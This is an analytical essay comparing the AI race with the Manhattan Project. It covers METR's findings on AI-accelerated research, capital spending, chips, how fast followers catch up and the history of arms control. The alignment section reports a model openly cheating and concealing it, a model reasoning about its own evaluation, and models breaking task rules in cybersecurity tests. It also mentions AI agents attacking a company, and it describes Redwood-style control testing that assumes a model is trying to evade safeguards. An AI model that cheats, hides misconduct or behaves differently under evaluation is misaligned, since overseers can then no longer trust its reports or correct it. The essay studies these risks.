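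AI has also become an input to its own development. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and published its findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration, about 80% of which METR attributed to the use of AI in research. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR also cautioned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement. If the finding is roughly right, the production function is shifting, and an estimate from 2025 is a poor guide to 2027.

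The closest counterpart to critical mass would be the training compute that AGI requires. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed several biological benchmarks for it, ranging from about 10²⁴ FLOP, the computation a human brain performs while growing up, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, the computation performed by all nervous systems over the history of evolution. Developers have since passed the lower figure without producing AGI by most definitions. Estimates of the critical mass also varied widely in November 1941, when the highest was fifty times the lowest. But engineers could build a plant for the highest of those estimates, whereas nobody can build a computer capable of a 10⁴¹ FLOP training run.

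### The six signals in late 2026

Levin and Maas had little evidence when they judged in 2020 that AI had probably not reached the runway. Almost no leading laboratory claimed to have a full roadmap to AGI. GPT-3, the most surprising model that year, cost an estimated $12 million to train, a small sum by military standards. The table applies their six signals to evidence from late 2026, and its ratings are judgements.

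| Signal | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-problems | Developers can list weaknesses, such as memory and judgement, but cannot show that fixing them would produce AGI | Partial |
| Production function | Good for prediction error, rough for checkable tasks, absent for AGI | Partial |
| Capital intensity | Computation increasingly does work that researchers used to do | Strong |
| Parallelism | Many teams and methods, mostly built on the same kind of neural network | Partial |
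| Feedback speed | Fast in coding and mathematics, slow where people must judge the result | Mixed |
| Behaviour of key actors | Very large spending, and published target dates | Strong, but easy to misread |

Capital intensity has changed most, because laboratories can now buy computation to do some of their research. By October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, and a tenth of researchers were using at least $23,000 worth. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. Levin and Maas had suggested that a crash programme would not yet work if top scientists admitted they could not usefully spend a far larger budget, but OpenAI's researchers clearly can.

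Sub-problems are the weakest of the six, because nobody can list them all without a better idea of what AGI is. Having many laboratories work in parallel is also less of a safeguard than it seems, because they share most of their assumptions. If large neural networks cannot reach AGI, most of the current approaches will fail together.

### Is the rest engineering?

Levin and Maas imagined that enlarging existing models might be enough to reach AGI, whether it came "at the level of GPT-5 or GPT-12". AGI did not arrive with GPT-5, but several laboratories now write as if the remaining work were mostly engineering. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had met its target of building an "automated research intern" by that month and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

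Meeting a target date is evidence that a problem is well specified. Los Alamos could not have scheduled a hydrogen bomb test in 1950, but it kept to its schedule once it had a workable concept. But OpenAI set its own target of building an AI "intern", defined it and judged the result. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but doesn't say how often the system must succeed. A month later, OpenAI's agents were completing about a third of tasks lasting four to eight hours.

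METR's work at Anthropic also supports the optimists. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computation or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. However, its view had changed several times as it investigated, and it had no confidence in that conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives its own development, less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that success on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to the rest of research, and METR's newer tasks give reason to doubt this.

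Others think important ideas are missing. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has said that current systems are less intelligent than a house cat because they cannot plan or reason well and do not understand the world. He wants machines that learn how the physical world behaves. Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit rules. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, defines AGI as an artificial scientist, able to plan useful experiments and learn cause and effect. He thinks scaling brings diminishing returns because models need far too many examples and too much energy. He expects AGI to require a fusion of methods.

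Bennett wrote that models built by scaling alone would always struggle with novelty. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence against that view. Using OpenAI's harness, it solved unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But the way it played looks much like the mixture of approximation and explicit reasoning that Bennett and Marcus had called for. Astra invented a compact notation for the rules of each game, and in a separate trial with a programming tool it wrote its own planners and search programs. The model assembled this mixture while playing, though, without anyone having to build it in for each game.

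Both sides can accept that ideas still matter. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that the staff who run the first stage of training credited people with every idea they considered central to Astra. Some said they developed ideas for a successor, released in November, in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. Others complained that agents lacked "research taste".

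The disagreement is about what kind of ideas are still needed. In 1944 Los Alamos knew what a new method of detonating plutonium had to achieve, but in 1950 nobody could describe in advance the idea it needed for the hydrogen bomb. Levin and Maas expected some theoretical problems even on the runway, but only ones that a large number of well-paid computer scientists could confidently expect to solve. Progress in coding and mathematics since 2020 fits this expectation fairly well. It is too early to tell for judgement and research direction, because developers don't yet have a reliable way to measure improvement in them.

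### Does "aligned" have a success test?

Alignment, which means getting an AI system to reliably do what its developers and users intend, is a less well specified goal than capability. Developers can check that a model can write a program by having it write one, but to check that it is aligned, they would have to know that it behaves well in situations they have not thought of, including those where it could get away with behaving badly.

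When OpenAI released Astra, it called it "our most aligned model". This is the developer's own claim, and it only compares Astra with earlier models, so it doesn't show how far there is to go. Even the direction of progress can be unclear. METR found Sol's open cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring, since if OpenAI could detect these, it would probably also detect something worse. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Cornish mine engineers knew that an engine burning less coal was better, but AI developers may not know whether a fall in detected misconduct means that models are behaving better or hiding it better.

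METR suggests ways to tell these apart. Developers can avoid penalising a model for what it writes in its private reasoning, so that it has less reason to disguise its intentions, and they can monitor how their own staff use it. But METR thinks the usual pre-release tests cannot tell them apart without deep access to a company's systems. It has concentrated on capability so far because it considers capability the more important limit on the danger from current models. METR (2026) did not try to assess alignment when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

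Some parts of alignment are easier to test than others. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "tame" technical problems, which have clear boundaries and criteria for success, from "wicked" ones, where the requirements are ambiguous and each attempted solution can create new difficulties. They classify making current models follow instructions as tame, and steering a population of rapidly changing AIs as wicked. Tests can expose failures on tame problems. In GDPx's alignment tests, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts. A model that broke none would have passed, but it might still fail in other circumstances.

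OpenAI hopes automated researchers will help solve alignment, and they may, particularly where the work consists of writing code and running experiments. But if agents do best when a computer can check the result, automation will tend to speed up capability research more than the parts of alignment that depend on judgement. OpenAI reports that documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, with the fastest growth after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. This figure measures effort, and there is no agreed measure of what the effort achieved.

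### Can a calculation bound the danger?

The physicists who ruled out the risk of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere could do so by comparing two rates, because their theory covered the event they feared. AI developers have no equation for the behaviour of a model more capable than any they have studied, so they cannot make a similar comparison.

Testing gives a weaker kind of bound. If a model shows no dangerous behaviour in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of such behaviour is below about 3 ÷ n. After 3,000 trials with no dangerous behaviour, the rate is probably below 0.1%, which would still allow up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as it does under test. That assumption is doubtful for the models that matter most, because METR observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation it was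 in.

In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, proposed a method closer to the physicists'. Developers assume that a model is trying to get past their safeguards and test whether the safeguards would stop it. Human experts play the part of the hostile model, attack the safeguards and record how often they succeed. Like a generous assumption about the temperature of an explosion, this removes one doubtful input from the argument, because developers need to estimate only the model's abilities, not its intentions. The experts' success rate is an upper bound on the model's only while the experts are at least as skilled as the model. Developers therefore have to repeat the test with each new model, and the method fails once a model can find attacks that no person would think of.

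## How do the speed and concentration of the AI race compare with the bomb's?

Companies are spending several times more on computing for AI, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project spent at its peak. Yet no company has pulled far ahead, and rivals usually match a new model within months. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the Trinity test, even with a stolen design. Part of this difference comes from how well each problem was specified, but commercial revenue and the falling cost of training a model matter at least as much.

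### Money

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought that an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, at about $80 billion a year, would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*, those four companies planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on the year before and about nine times Levin and Maas's figure. Adjusting for economic growth since 2020 makes the gap smaller. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy would now be about $122 billion a year, and the four companies' planned spending is about six times that. The total had barely changed by the end of October, at $720–740 billion, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*.

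This money pays for all of the companies' data centres, including those that store files and run ordinary websites, and for Amazon's warehouses. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) reported that about 75% of planned spending by these four and Oracle was for AI. At that share, about $544 billion of the $725 billion would be for AI, or four and a half times the Manhattan Project's peak. Some of the increase reflects higher prices. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of its $190 billion budget to more expensive memory chips and other components. Many of the new machines will run existing models for customers instead of developing better ones.

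The four companies are also rivals, so nobody controls the whole sum. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American AI computing in one organisation would give the largest project four to five times the computing it has now. But even one company can reach the old benchmark of $122 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent, expects to spend about $200 billion this year, and three-quarters of that would exceed the benchmark. Levin and Maas underestimated what private firms could afford, although this doesn't mean that any firm spends this much on pursuing AGI.

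Data centres earn money long before anyone builds AGI, which a half-built uranium plant could not do. In early 2026 Google's quarterly cloud revenue rose 63% to $20 billion, and customers had signed contracts worth another $460 billion. The Manhattan Project depended wholly on public money. Its cost rose from an original estimate of $148 million to a final $2.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In 1944 leaders of Congress essentially gave the project a "blank check" while knowing almost nothing about it.

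AI companies have to keep persuading investors. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent about $45 billion more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in, whereas a year earlier they had $36 billion left over. Alphabet's shares fell 13% after the results. A loss of confidence among shareholders could slow this race even if the research were going well.

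### How much time can money buy?

Companies can build computing capacity quickly. According to *AI data centers*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, the record capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate that more than triples it each year.

Berg and Ho estimated that a national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That would be about 500 times larger than any known run when they wrote, and about two years ahead of the existing trend. Pooling the country's chips would account for roughly one of those years. They assumed ample money and political support, but named some delays that money might not remove. Large power plants have usually taken about five years to build, and developers need to do trial runs, one after another, before they attempt a much bigger model.

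Reaching a given amount of computation two years early doesn't necessarily mean reaching AGI two years early, because scaling laws don't show which abilities extra computation will bring. Groves, by contrast, knew that a plant with twice the output would supply material for twice as many bombs.

### How many developers are in the race?

If, as Belfield argues, nobody was racing the Allies, the wartime bomb had one serious developer. The number for AI depends on how far behind a company can be and still count as part of the race. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives the scores of seven leading developers' models in May 2026. All seven models have newer rivals by now, but the gaps between their scores are still informative.

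| Developer | Country | Model | Score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4.2 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7.8 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 | 9.2 |
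| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 9.4 |

Eight points correspond to about four months of progress, so at least four American companies were within roughly two months of one another, and at least three Chinese companies were within five months of the leader. The order of the top four is uncertain because the margins of error overlap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found similar spacing six months earlier. On its scale, the ten best models were within 0.2 units of each other and the best score was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the tenth model was about four months behind the first.

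In Fudenberg and colleagues' model of a patent race, a follower that can't overtake the leader gives up, because only one firm can profit. AI companies that fall behind have good reason to continue, since customers will buy a slightly worse model if it is cheap enough. La Nación's *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan* reports that Chinese models handle more than 30% of American companies' processing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, at prices up to 90% lower. The second country to build an atomic bomb couldn't recover its costs by selling to the public.

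### Are chips the new uranium?

The chips that train AI models are the nearest counterpart to fissile material. They are scarce and expensive, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, although Google and others design their own. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML can build the machines that print their finest circuits. Three companies, two in South Korea and one in the United States, supply nearly all the high-speed memory. A shortage at any stage can delay everyone, and Microsoft expects to be short of capacity until at least the end of 2026.

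Groves's near-monopoly on uranium ore weakened once prospectors found more. TSMC and ASML's hold on chipmaking should last longer, because a rival has to learn many difficult manufacturing steps. China is trying to learn them, partly because the United States has restricted its access to advanced chips since 2022.

But a developer can use chips without owning them, whereas a government building a bomb must physically possess the enriched uranium. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* notes that American rules forbid the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese firms but do not stop those firms from using computing power remotely.

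Chips also lose their value much faster than plutonium does. Nearly all the plutonium made in 1945 would still be plutonium today, while Google expects its servers to last six years. A country with the best chips therefore has to keep replacing them to stay ahead, and one cut off from new chips falls further behind each year.

AI differs most from the bomb once a model has been trained. Every new bomb needs more fissile material, but a model is a computer file that people can copy in minutes. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. A shortage of chips can therefore limit who trains a leading model and how widely they can use it, but it does much less to stop someone from running a copy they have stolen or downloaded.

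### How quickly do followers catch up?

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so these models' scores give a rough measure of how fast abilities spread. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months.

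The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. La Nación reports that the American government puts the best Chinese models nine months behind. Even nine months is less than a fifth of the time the Soviet Union took.

Reasoning models show how a public demonstration can speed up imitation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The company published charts showing that accuracy improved with more of this training and with longer reasoning. It kept the method's details secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its lead. Google released an experimental reasoning model that December.

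The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, which *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes as the first really capable open reasoning model. R1 came four months after o1-preview, whereas open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek published R1's parameters and described how it had trained the model, so later followers had even less to work out. Anthropic and xAI released reasoning models in February. Ho and colleagues found that every model that set a new record on their scale between October 2024 and late 2025 was a reasoning model.

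Rivals learned from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked and roughly where to look, much as other countries had learned from Hiroshima and the Smyth Report. Unlike those countries, they already had most of what they needed. DeepSeek made R1 by applying the new training to a large model it had already built, and later put the cost of that step at about $294,000. It had also published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics early in 2024, so it might have produced something like R1 without OpenAI's example. By the time R1 appeared, OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3.

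AI developers can also learn directly from a leader's product, whereas a government could not have learned to make plutonium by studying the effects of another country's bomb. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models.

### A requirement that falls every year

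Physics fixes the critical mass of uranium-235 under given conditions, so a bare sphere still requires 46 kilograms, as it did in 1945. But the training compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling as developers find better methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimate that it falls about sixfold each year, with a range from 1 (no fall) to 50. For the most compute-efficient models, they estimate a ninefold annual fall, with a range of 3 to 40.

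Suppose that training a model with a certain ability costs $1 billion today and the price of computation stays the same. The table shows what training a model with the same ability would cost later.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 3 times | $333 million | $111 million | $37 million |
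| 6 times | $167 million | $28 million | $4.6 million |
| 9 times | $111 million | $12 million | $1.4 million |
| 50 times | $20 million | $400,000 | $8,000 |

At the central rate, a small company could afford a project in three years that only a giant company can afford today. If the critical mass had fallen at that rate after 1945, a bomb would have needed only about 210 grams of uranium-235 by 1948. Owning most of the world's enrichment plants would then have protected the United States only very briefly.

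The range is so wide because Ho and colleagues had little data on how much ability rises with training compute when the method stays the same. They estimated this from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and then attributed to better methods any progress at the frontier that extra compute could not explain. With two of the families, they found that the training compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of four or five each year. The third gave a factor of twenty, which they distrust. They also assumed that better methods save the same proportion of compute for small models as for large ones. Their measure leaves out the computation a model uses to answer questions, and reasoning models use a lot of it. Some of the apparent saving may therefore be computation moved from training to use.

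Better methods alone don't seem to explain how fast followers catch up. Epoch AI lists GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.0 points and an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh as much. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, it would have dropped by a factor of only about 2.3 in that time, and even a fiftyfold yearly fall would have cut it by only about 6.4. Moonshot may have gained from distillation or tuned its model to the tests, or the estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI marks as speculative, may be too high.

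The leaders also use better methods, which Ho and colleagues estimate would raise the frontier by about 0.3 units a year even if developers stopped increasing training compute. So the best model can become more expensive to build while last year's best becomes much cheaper. Epoch AI projects that the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP will grow from one in February 2025 to about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The danger may stay with a handful of companies if it comes from having the best model. But if a model is dangerous once it reaches a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the number of developers who could build one will keep growing.

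### How much of this is due to specification?

The speed of construction in AI is consistent with a well-specified problem. Companies know how to turn money into data centres and data centres into lower prediction error, so they can commit hundreds of billions of dollars in advance. Quick imitation is also consistent with a well-specified problem, since a follower can repeat a step once someone has shown that it works. But models of well-specified races also suggest that a leader should be hard to overtake, and in AI the leads are short. Open publication, distillation and falling compute requirements explain the short leads better than uncertainty about the goal does.

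Today's large AI budgets are limited evidence that AGI is well specified, because cloud contracts and sales of existing models could justify much of the investment even if AGI were impossible. Levin and Maas, by contrast, treated very large budgets as a sign that a crash programme could build AGI.

The AI race has no finish line, which is consistent with a poorly specified problem. The Manhattan Project's funding fell quickly after the war, once it had done what it was set up to do. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch of GPT-6 Astra by welcoming his audience to the era of AGI. The race continued, and within two months Amazon and Google had both told investors that they would spend considerably more in 2027.

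## Do rivals agree on limits more easily when the danger can be stated in numbers?

Numbers make a limit easier to check, because inspectors know what to count, but they do little to make rivals want one. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments both knew that whoever controlled uranium controlled the atomic bomb, but they could not agree on limits. In 1972 they agreed to ban biological weapons, which have no comparable unit, and the Soviet Union then secretly broke the ban on a vast scale. Known quantities can also make agreement harder, because each government can see from them that an all-out effort would probably succeed.

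### From cooperation to a sprint

Levin and Maas argue that this second effect could arrive suddenly. They start with a government that sees AGI as distant and poorly understood. Supporting international rules brings it good publicity and less competition, while breaking them would bring only modest gains, such as better tools for cyberwarfare. The government concludes that no amount of money would let it sprint to AGI.

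Once basic research has divided the problem of building AGI into parts that engineers can solve, each state is tempted to start building it, because the first to succeed might gain a decisive advantage. Each can also reason that its rivals will reach the same conclusion, so it starts at once, even if it still doubts that the science is ready. Levin and Maas stress that this could happen even if no state wanted AGI in order to dominate others.

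To test the argument with made-up values, suppose that two states each gain 4 if both hold back. Sprinting uses up 2 and has a chance q of working. If it works, the winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10. If a lone sprint fails, the sprinter loses only the 2 it used and the other state gets 0. If both sprint, each uses up 2 and they have equal chances of winning.

A lone sprinter expects 10q − 2, which beats the 4 from mutual restraint only if q is above 60%. A state whose rival is sprinting expects to lose 10q by holding back and 2 by joining in, so it should join in if q is above 20%. Between those two values, each state's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to sprint.

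| Chance that a sprint works | When a state should sprint |
|---|---|
| 10% | Never |
| 30% | If it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to sprint |
| 40% | If it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to sprint |
| 50% | If it thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to sprint |
| Above 60% | Always |

Levin and Maas describe the last row, a prisoner's dilemma in which both states sprint although both would do better if neither did. In the middle rows, an agreement can survive if the states trust each other enough. A clearer specification raises q, so an agreement can withstand less suspicion, but it may also help inspectors reduce that suspicion.

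Fast detection helps even in the last row. If a state's rival would notice a sprint and join in, the state has to choose between a payoff of 4 from mutual restraint and −2 from a race.

The history of the bomb supports Levin and Maas only in part. Fear of a German bomb helped start the Manhattan Project. But the German army and Stalin's government also had evidence that a bomb was feasible, and the German army did not sprint, while Stalin's government did not until August 1945. A roadmap led to a sprint only where a government also thought it could spare the resources.

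Levin and Maas nevertheless want experts to publish measures of how close the runway is. They argue that this would give everyone warning, whereas governments working in private would have to guess. This is a problem for their main argument, because governments could use the same measures to decide when to start. Publication is safer if it comes early, while q is still low and states have time to set up inspections.

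### A plan built on uranium

The first serious proposal for limits on nuclear technology followed directly from the specification of the bomb. Early in 1946 the American government appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. Oppenheimer led its technical consultants. The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, has a chapter called "The Problem Has Definable Boundaries". The consultants could say that control had to start with uranium, because every route to a bomb began there.

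*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that inspection alone would not work, because no inspectors could police nations as long as they competed in the same dangerous work. It proposed to take away nations' right to engage in "certain well defined activities" and give it to an international body. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), this body, the Atomic Development Authority, would have owned the world's uranium mines and run the plants that made fissile material. It would have placed its plants in many countries, so that no state could seize them all if the scheme collapsed.

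This would have made cheating easier to recognise. Any national enrichment plant would have broken the rules, so inspectors would not have had to judge whether a government meant to use its plant for power or for bombs.

Under the plan, countries could still run their own power stations on "denatured" fuel that was supposed to be useless for weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing isn't technically possible, although people believed in it at the time. Their claim is fair for plutonium, but a supplier can dilute uranium-235 with uranium-238, although a state with an enrichment plant can undo the dilution. In April 1946 the State Department (1946) released a statement from scientists to correct public misunderstandings about how much safety denaturing could provide. So the boundary between safe and dangerous work was less clear than the chapter title suggested.

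### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. His plan left more of the mining and refining to private industry. It called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and removed the great powers' right to veto that punishment. It would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

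A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse order. His plan required states to destroy all atomic bombs within three months and left each country to punish violators under its own laws. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was generally understood as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Stalin was committed to having his own bomb and would not admit foreign inspectors. Many American officials thought their monopoly would last for years, so they saw little need to give anything up. The two governments also disagreed over Poland, Germany and Iran. None of these obstacles came from doubt about what a bomb required.

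The numbers did create one obstacle, because countries have reason to hide any quantity that matters enough to limit. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its uranium reserves and of its scientific progress. Baruch's plan asked it to reveal its reserves and progress before the United States had given up anything.

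Inspection would also have endangered the Soviet Union by revealing which few factories mattered to its atomic program, since an enemy could use that information to bomb them. The Soviets had reason to fear this. In 1949 George Eliot, a leading American military analyst, called for an ultimatum requiring the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have reassured Washington without seeming to threaten Moscow's survival.

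They conclude that clearer policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. Success might have required equal military power on both sides, or a different Soviet leader. This is a judgement about one case, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, but there is strong evidence that Stalin would never have accepted such a plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

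### Eight kilograms of plutonium

Today's nuclear inspections are a weaker form of the control that Acheson and Lilienthal's consultants wanted. States keep their own plants, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts material from them. To decide how closely to look, the agency uses a "significant quantity" for each material. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, gives the current values:

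| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes |

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It allows for material a bomb-maker would lose during manufacture, and it differs from a critical mass. The figure for highly enriched uranium is well below the bare-sphere critical mass because a designer can compress the metal and surround it with neutron-reflecting material.

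Inspectors try to visit often enough to notice if a significant quantity disappears. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the rule that detection time should roughly match the time a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb parts, assuming it has already prepared everything else. The IAEA aims to detect diversion within about one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still in used reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. As in the two-state example, early warning matters because a government that expects to be caught within a month can't count on being the only one racing.

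These figures are partly political. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, less than the IAEA's figure of 8, and the US Department of Energy uses 4. Moore points out that if the IAEA also adopted 4, it would need to inspect about twice as often. The agency is already short of money, so any change would be contentious among its member states. An agreed number can stay in use after the technical case for it has failed, because changing it would also change how much inspection is needed and who has to fund it.

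Counting also has physical limits. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and samples. They also can't account for material they don't know exists. According to the IAEA's glossary, the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states led the agency to seek wider powers in the 1990s, which resulted in a new model agreement in 1997.

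The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required most countries to accept such inspections, opened for signature in 1968, although the physics of the bomb had changed little since 1946. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The known quantities let inspectors check compliance with the treaty, but the change in the superpowers' interests explains its timing much better.

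### A ban with nothing to count

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It doesn't specify the quantities, and a figure would have been of little use because a few living cells can grow into a large stock within days. An inspector who confirmed that a laboratory held only one gram would know almost nothing about how much it could soon have. Much of the equipment for growing germs for weapons is also used to make vaccines.

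The Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible.

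Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories.

More than 180 states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, so rivals can agree on a limit that isn't stated in numbers. Agreement may even be easier without numbers, because a dishonest government risks very little by making a promise that nobody can check. The comparison with the bomb is imperfect, because the United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders saw little military use for them when they had nuclear ones. Still, a ban is harder to check when there is nothing to count. For more than a decade, Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was cheating and had no agreed way to find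 out.

### A known threshold and an unknown one

In laboratory experiments, whether a group cooperates to avoid a shared danger can depend on whether its members know exactly where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany play a game in forty groups of ten, with ten groups for each of four versions.

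Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player in the group, but if the group bought too few, all its members suffered a heavy loss. Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither the proposal nor the pledge was binding.

In the basic version, the group had to buy 150 chips to prevent each player from losing €15. In the others, the loss was somewhere between €10 and €20, the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, or both were uncertain. A computerised spinning wheel set the unknown values after the players bought their chips.

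| Version | Average total proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that suffered the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything known | 152 | 147 | 151 | 2 of 10 |
| Loss uncertain | 149 | 144 | 156 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain | 166 | 158 | 77 | 10 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 167 | 155 | 80 | 10 of 10 |

Groups that didn't know the threshold proposed and pledged more than the others but bought about half as many chips. Both failures in the basic version happened because a single player bought far fewer chips than promised.

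The players' incentives explain the pattern. The group can reach a threshold of 150 if each player buys 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive. If the others do so, a player who leaves out the five expensive chips saves €5 but loses €15 because the group misses the threshold, so each player has a financial reason to keep the promise.

When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip bought within that range lowers the risk of disaster by only one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the regular payment, which is less than the €1 the chip costs. For the ten players together, it is worth €2. The group would therefore do best to buy 200 chips, but each member does better by leaving the expensive ones for others to buy.

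Some uncertainty is tolerable. If the range had been less than about 16 chips wide, the same arithmetic would have given each player a selfish reason to help reach the top of it. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, a later study by Barrett and Dannenberg, tested for such a dividing line and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty close to it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports evidence that groups cooperate more when they know a dangerous threshold exists, even if they don't know exactly where, than when there isn't one.

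### How far the climate game applies to a race

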